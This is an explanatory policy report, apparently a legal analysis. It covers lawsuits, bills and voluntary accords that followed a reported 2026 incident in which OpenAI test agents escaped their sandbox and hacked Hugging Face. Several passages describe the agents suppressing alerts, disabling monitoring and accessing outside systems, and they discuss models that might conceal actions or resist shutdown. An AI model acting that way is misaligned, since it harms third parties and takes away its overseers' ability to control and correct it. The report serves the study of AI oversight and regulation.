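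To obtain an injunction, the state must show that the misconduct is likely to continue or happen again. OpenAI can argue that its repairs have removed that danger. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) lists stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on the ability to intervene quickly. California's rules of evidence generally prevent the state from using later repairs to prove earlier fault, but OpenAI can still cite them to oppose an injunction.

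In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's complaint also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If the court accepts that finding, safeguards that are adequate in 2026 may not be adequate a year later.

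That would also make an injunction hard to write. If the judge orders "adequate monitoring", OpenAI has to guess what is adequate, but if the order specifies software, it may soon be out of date. Johnson notes that METR and similar groups have testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. The court would have to decide whether that is enough, probably with help from an outside expert who could inspect OpenAI's tests and report back.

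### Does it matter that other companies have the same problem?

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a weak legal defence, because an attorney general can sue one company before others. Attorney General Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The argument may also hurt OpenAI, because it would be hard for the company to call an escape unforeseeable while saying that the whole industry knows about the problem.

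The objection is stronger as a point about policy. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep using the methods a court had ordered OpenAI to abandon. They might improve their tests to avoid being sued, but a rule for the whole industry would require legislation or a separate case against each company.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and the bypassing of a paywall around vote counts in Georgia. News reports cited in the complaint attribute the last two to Anthropic's models.

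LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to halt further development. Unlike Bonta, they are private claimants, who under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property through the practice they complain about. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Even if the groups meet it, they are asking for far more than California is. A judge can order a company to repair a leaking test environment without deciding whether the company should exist, but a freeze on new models would require the court to weigh the risks of frontier AI against all its benefits, a decision judges usually leave to legislators.

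### The other inquiries

Detrow and Myrow report that the FTC opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face attack and that such investigations can take years. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the attack didn't cause the investigation, though it may have changed its priorities.

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, so the commission, like California, can act before anyone is harmed. It can demand documents and testimony, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of that ban. Many cases end in a settlement where the company accepts years of outside checks and risks fines if it breaks the terms.

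Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. The demand makes it legally risky for OpenAI to delete evidence, even by letting an automatic process erase old logs, but it doesn't accuse the company of anything.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, and senators held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. Congressional investigators can question executives and publish their findings, but they can't impose penalties. Hawley's inquiry may also weaken in January, when his party moves into the minority, because subpoenas normally require the support of a committee's chair or majority.

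| Who acted | Power used | Against whom | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Suit filed 16 November; no ruling when filed |
| Four advocacy groups | Unfair Competition Law, as private claimants | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Suit filed 12 November |
| Fifteen other states | Demand to preserve evidence | OpenAI | Demand made |
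| Federal Trade Commission | Investigation of business practices | AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation open |
| Senator Hawley | Congressional oversight | OpenAI | Investigation opened in September |
| Watchdog group | Public accusation under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Made in February; OpenAI denied it |

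## What has been proposed in the US Congress?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, though members had proposed many, from a compulsory off switch to a ban on superintelligence. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, House members introduced the two most detailed bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal government order a company to shut down an AI system, but because the bill has an exception for testing, it may not cover the attack that its sponsors cite in support of it. The FRONTIER Act, which has no such general exception, would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours. It would also let the government suspend work on an unreleased model.

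### Which companies the Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. The bill would apply to a company that runs a qualifying AI system, offers it to others through an online service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Because this threshold is set in dollars, a developer could use twice as much computing power before reaching it if those prices halved.

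The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so it could change them to cover dangerous systems they had missed. It could not revise the definition of an incident.

The act refers to hosted services, programming interfaces and "similar" mechanisms, so it may not cover a developer that only publishes its model weights for download. Even if it does, a shutdown order couldn't recall downloaded copies. When Lieu called in August for Congress to pass the bill that year, he pointed to hacks by "closed-weight models", which developers keep on servers they control (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

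### What would count as an incident

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The act lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
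- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the act calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include subverting a monitoring mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Three of the federal act's four kinds of incident require no harm, while California, New York and Illinois require an injury or a very large loss for every kind except deception of the developer. The federal act may be too broad. It sets no minimum size for a loss-of-control scenario, so an unwanted purchase like the one OpenAI's Operator made might qualify, and officials could receive many trivial reports.

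However, none of the four qualifies if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

### From a report to a shutdown order

The act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company first slows the system or disables one capability, then suspends it, and shuts it down only if the danger justifies it. A hospital that depends on the system might switch to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

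The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The sponsors' press release described this as a power over systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The power in the bill's text is narrower than that description because an incident must already have happened, but also broader because the incident need not have hurt anybody.

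The company would then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its users where feasible and confirm that it had obeyed, which government inspectors would check. A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

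Under the act, fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, such as by ignoring a shutdown order. The act would excuse trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days of finding them.

Some critics object that a sufficiently capable model might resist being shut down. Lieu treats that possibility as a reason for the bill, warning in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that powerful systems may "resist human intervention" and must therefore have kill switches. His argument supports building the controls early, but it doesn't establish that they would always work.

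Supporters also make a commercial argument. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers able to monitor and stop their agents would win customers their competitors couldn't.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face attack?

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reported that lawmakers cited OpenAI's failed test as evidence that voluntary commitments were not enough. Yet OpenAI could argue that the attack was not a covered incident because it happened during structured testing. Its agents were working through hacking exercises when they broke out.

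The government could reply that the test covered only the sandbox, so what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers was "outside" the testing. The act's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment, and OpenAI's was no longer controlled. But the act also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define, and a court could easily decide that this includes a badly contained test.

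OpenAI could also rely on the requirement that a company offer its system to third parties, because it never offered the research model behind most of the attack. This defence is weaker, because OpenAI would probably meet all three conditions through its public models, and the act then refers to any "covered technology of such covered entity". An unreleased model could qualify on computing cost alone. A developer that offered no system to third parties would not be covered, however dangerous its experiments.

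The exception leads to odd results. In May, OpenAI agents reached the internet without permission during training, which isn't necessarily testing. The act might therefore have required a report of that escape, which caused no known harm, but not of the break-in at Hugging Face.

One explanation is that the drafters did not know about the attack. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. Some exception is reasonable, because developers might run fewer tests designed to provoke failures if they had to report every failure. But the sponsors could limit the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment. California's exception is already narrower, because it applies only to tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question.

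Even without the exception, a shutdown order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not connect the break-in with its agents until a week after the break-in ended. An order could still have been of some use after that, because OpenAI did not shut down the last known working copy from the research model's family until 29 July.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires developers to plan

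The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) relies less on emergencies and more on routine supervision. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer's duties grow with its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

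| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Incident reports; a public report on each released model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk plan; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

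The spending test can cover a company that has raised billions but has few customers. Supporters say in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this approach also spares smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

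A large developer's risk plan would cover largely the same topics as the safety frameworks that California requires. California lets each developer set its own standard, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the federal plans. The developer would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another schedule the under secretary accepted.

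An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its plan. Unlike California's SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections.

### The licensed verifiers

The biggest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan was good enough, since a company can fully comply with a bad plan. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the act the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it leaves technical standards to verifiers, who can update them as AI changes, instead of fixing them in statute.

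The process would move quickly by the standards of regulation:

1. At least every six months, the verifier reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends Commerce its response and the verifier's opinion.

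If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it could not stop a model itself. The text penalises a developer for failing to respond to a recommended correction, but does not make every correction compulsory. Commerce would decide by regulation when the developer must make the change.

Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. They would have no reliable probabilities to work with, and neither do courts when they make a similar calculation to decide whether a company was careless. The test is also permissive if applied as simple arithmetic. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a one in ten chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion,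 though few people would willingly accept those odds. Regulations could, and probably should, require more caution.

Independence is another difficulty, because the developer would choose and pay its verifier. The act would require conflict-of-interest rules and let Commerce revoke a licence. But only a handful of companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might encourage firms to enter a risky market, but it would remove one of their reasons to be strict.

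### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack under FRONTIER?

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident has the same structure as the one in the state laws, but omits the wording that excluded the Hugging Face attack from most of that definition. Theft of model weights and "loss of control" would be reportable even if nobody were injured. The only exemption for tests would cover deception of the developer in a test the developer designed to elicit it.

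OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control. The act doesn't define the term, so the company could point to the International AI Safety Report's narrow definition, under which nobody lost control because OpenAI could still stop its agents. That reading would be strained, because under an incident-reporting law problems need to be reported before they become permanent. The drafters could remove the doubt by adopting the European Code's wording.

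OpenAI might also argue that the act does not cover an unreleased model in a laboratory experiment, because the model was not "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce. But the act repeatedly mentions internal use, and the official incident report would have to state whether internal use was involved.

The 72-hour deadline works as it does in New York and Illinois, so by OpenAI's account of events the report would have been due on 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. Commerce might argue for an earlier date because of the warnings in May and June. A developer that missed the deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day.

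### The power to suspend development

Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe would mean, as in California, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Commerce could act before an incident occurred, which Homeland Security could not do under the Kill Switch Act.

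The secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the secretary could issue the order before giving the developer that chance. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, during which the developer could ask Commerce for a hearing but could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only by making new findings. A federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

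Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. This part of the act is much harsher than the Kill Switch Act because it allows prison sentences, though it punishes disobedience to a specific order and not the conduct of an AI agent.

The power is harder to apply to the July attack than the reporting rule is. The damage was far below $1 billion, but the secretary would have to assess what might happen next. Hundreds of agents had coordinated a break-in after the company's repairs had failed, so one could reasonably fear that a later test would do much more damage, though a court might demand stronger evidence. An order could also cover only tests that lacked particular safeguards, so OpenAI might have been able to resume its work once it had secured the sandbox.

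The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act could conflict. FRONTIER would bar every other federal authority, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to FRONTIER's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section. If Congress passed both unchanged, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that officials had really acted on a future risk rather than a past incident.

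### Trahan's November rewrite

As introduced, FRONTIER would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) paraphrases Trahan's office as saying the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal act.

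On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a new version that would displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the 72-hour deadline survived, it would presumably replace California's 15 days, while a state could still demand a report within 24 hours. Other comparisons would be harder, because a law can easily be stricter on audits but looser on deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

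The rewrite would also widen incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. It would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, where AI does much of the work of creating its successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

### The Senate negotiations

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a separate bill. It would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and its developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators also discussed letting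 the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish which precautions would count as reasonable.

A power to block releases would not have affected OpenAI's research model, because the company never planned to release it. Cruz has also said the bill is about biological and nuclear threats, which would exclude an agent that steals credentials. The duty of care might cover more cases if it applied to how companies test their models as well as how they design them.

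In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered this the most likely route to action in 2026, despite disputes over how far it should go. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) said the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

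### Other proposals

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would learn about dangerous behaviour before customers encountered it, but the ban on release, like the Senate negotiators' proposal, would not affect a company that used its model only internally.

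Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework fits the July attack better. It would require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI would almost certainly have to report its sandbox failure under these rules.

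The Stop Rogue AI Act, from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for using AI agents securely. The standards would call for several layers of protection, so that one failure would not let an agent escape. This is sensible engineering advice, given that OpenAI's barriers and monitoring both failed in July. But the standards would protect outsiders only if companies followed them, and NIST normally can't require companies to do so.

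The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Crowell & Moring list some of its criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. The models that broke into Hugging Face would arguably qualify already if meeting any one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, the ban on release might not apply for years, and the bill's main effect until then would be the pause.

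Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, and would set criminal penalties for employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act, which would have NIST lead the testing of models and would prohibit software for bypassing safety controls. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would support voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities.

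Anthropic has offered its own outline for a transparency law. The version it published in July 2025 would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each model. It would also protect whistleblowers and make it illegal to lie about compliance, but it would not let officials stop a model.

### What can still pass before January

Bills that have not become law will lapse when the new Congress sits in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

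| Proposal | Coverage | Trigger | Government power and penalty | Status at early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies selling access to costly AI systems | Covered incident outside testing | Restrict or shut down a system; up to $20 million a day | Introduced in the House on 23 July; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Incident for a report; imminent catastrophic risk for a suspension | Suspend development, release or internal use; up to $10 million a day, or prison, for defying an order | Introduced in the House on 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
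| Senate negotiators' draft | The most advanced models | Release of a model judged unsafe | Demand proof, send auditors, block release | No text by mid-September |
| Cantwell framework | AI developers | Material safety or security incident | Require prompt reports | Policy outline |
| Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill | Models above 10^26 operations | Release of a model | Compulsory testing; at least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not enacted |
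| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations using AI agents | None | NIST writes standards | Proposed in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | Release, or continued development | Ban release; pause development | Introduced in both chambers in September; not enacted |

In September, Obernolte hoped FRONTIER would get a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. He had originally combined its subject with research, education and workforce measures in a 269-page draft, which he then split into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), FRONTIER went to a different lead committee, Energy and Commerce.

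Obernolte planned to recombine the parts for the December vote. Trahan's full text is unpublished and Obernolte does not yet support her changes, so passing FRONTIER in the last weeks of the session would require an unusually fast agreement. Trahan has little reason to hurry, because her party takes control of both chambers in January.

The yearly defence bill is a more realistic way to pass AI legislation before then. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House support using it to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would affect who can train powerful models, but they wouldn't require an American developer to report or stop an escaped agent.

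## What has been agreed without binding law?

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to stop their AI models from hacking other people's systems. The one-page accord describes the July attack on Hugging Face more closely than any American AI statute in force, but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Most other promises about AI systems that act beyond their developers' intent also carry no penalty. Some of these promises are still enforceable, usually because a company has misled somebody about keeping them.

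### The White House Accord

The signatories were President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

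The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
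3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The first promise covers training, so it applies to unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack. The second promise is relevant to the June alert that OpenAI's staff misjudged. None of the four steps requires a company to tell the government or the public about an escape. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor or method.

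The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the self-policing accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Experts made the same criticism of the pledges President Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, which regulators were not going to enforce either (The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House*, 2023).

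Trump called the Accord "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

The promises became more specific on 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Outsiders can notice a missed deadline, but the White House mentioned no consequence for missing one.

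### Vetting under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. It encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days. A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says Trump put off signing that version because the industry objected.

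The White House kept the framework for these reviews private. It discussed the rules with the large AI companies in early August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the vetting is voluntary in name only. It says officials in effect license frontier models by deciding what standards they must meet, who sees them early and when they can go on sale, without authority from Congress. There is some evidence of pressure. According to Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5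 model. A developer that knows officials can do this has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. Just Security, a law and policy journal, finds key parts of the order undefined but adds that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest.

Such pressure may make the reviews effective, but secret standards make it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. A review before release would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model.

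### What the companies promised on their own

Anthropic published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, years before California required one. The policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful one, a problem that the AI employees' letter in July also acknowledged.

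In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators might have connected the warnings that different OpenAI teams saw between May and July. How useful they are will depend on what they can see and whether they can report dangers outside the company.

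Three state legislators had asked for something similar on 4 September. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, urged the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework and let third parties verify it. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

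Competitors that agree to slow AI development take a legal risk. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so give customers less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

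The claimants will have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise a rival's essay in public haven't necessarily made one. If they did, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption or for legislation (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, 2026). His position is strong on embedded evaluators, which each company can admit by itself, but weaker on coordinating the pace. The Accord may face the same problem because its signatories agreed to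 meet regularly to set standards (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A promise can acquire legal force in three main ways.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are doing so. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

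**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. Four days after Biden announced the 2023 pledges, a law firm argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them on this basis. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, cite a press report that an unnamed FTC official thought so too. They dislike the idea because it would turn a promise the White House had called voluntary into an obligation.

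The FTC's proposed policy on AI concerns companies that intentionally design systems to pursue undisclosed objectives, such as ideological goals, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. That doesn't describe an agent that hacks someone against its developer's wishes. The ordinary rule against misleading statements would still apply, for example to a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord but had never hired an auditor.

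A customer can enforce a safety promise that is part of its contract with the developer. Outsiders usually can't, unless the contract was meant to benefit them.

Suppose a large developer publishes a promise that staff will review every serious alert from its agent tests within one hour, day or night, but has nobody on duty at weekends. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an agent escapes and sets off an alert. By the time someone reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 55 hours later, the agent has copied another company's files.

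If the broken promise is in the developer's safety framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million under SB 53. If the developer has also announced that it complies with the framework, that announcement is a second violation. The good-faith exception is unlikely to help, because the developer drew up the staff rota itself.

The attorney general can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, since the promise was false when the developer made it. If the developer had emailed it to 40,000 California customers and a court counted each email as a violation, the maximum penalty would be 40,000 × $2,500, or $100 million. The court could impose much less. A hospital whose contract included the promise could claim for losses caused by the delay, up to any cap in the contract. The company whose files the agent copied has no contract with the developer, but could cite the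 promise in a negligence claim as evidence of what reasonable care required.

Small changes to the facts would weaken most of these claims. If the developer had said only that it "aims to review alerts promptly", it would be hard to show that the developer broke a promise. Lawyers already suggest this kind of wording for companies' climate pledges. Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season* suggests that it may be prudent to describe climate initiatives as aspirations instead of commitments to specific results. Stricter enforcement could therefore lead AI companies to make vaguer promises.

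The developer could also have openly withdrawn the promise on the Friday. It would then have deceived nobody on the Saturday, although SB 53 would require it to publish and justify the change within 30 days, and the hospital's contract would still bind it. Rules against deception stop a company from pretending to keep a promise, but they generally let it abandon one publicly, as Anthropic did in February.

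### International agreements

| Agreement | Who is bound | What it requires about loss of control | If they don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Nobody legally; 16 companies signed at first | Companies define intolerable risks, and don't develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below that level | No penalty |
| Council of Europe AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024 | States that ratify it | No specific duty; states must have measures to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Other parties can raise the matter; no fines |
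| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, created in August 2025 | Nobody | No duty; the panel reviews evidence and governments discuss policy | Nothing to enforce |
| US-China dialogue, announced in September 2026 | Nobody, on the published terms | No published duty to prevent or report an escape; the two governments plan talks and a channel for AI incidents | No published penalty |

The Seoul commitments are the most demanding on paper because they include a promise not to develop a model at all in extreme cases. But each company decides what level of risk is intolerable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and an agent's escape would have broken either company's commitments only if the risk had passed the level that company had set.

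The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drew up the only treaty in the table. The United States signed the treaty in 2024 but would not be bound by it until ratification. The treaty doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore cover a test that exposed people's private data. Even then, the duty would fall on the state, which could choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies.

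The channel between Washington and Beijing could help prevent retaliation in an emergency. If AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and the company could not tell whose they were, as Hugging Face could not in July, Chinese officials might suspect an American attack. The American government could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, but it would first have to know about the escape, and no federal law requires developers to report one.

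### Speed against reliability

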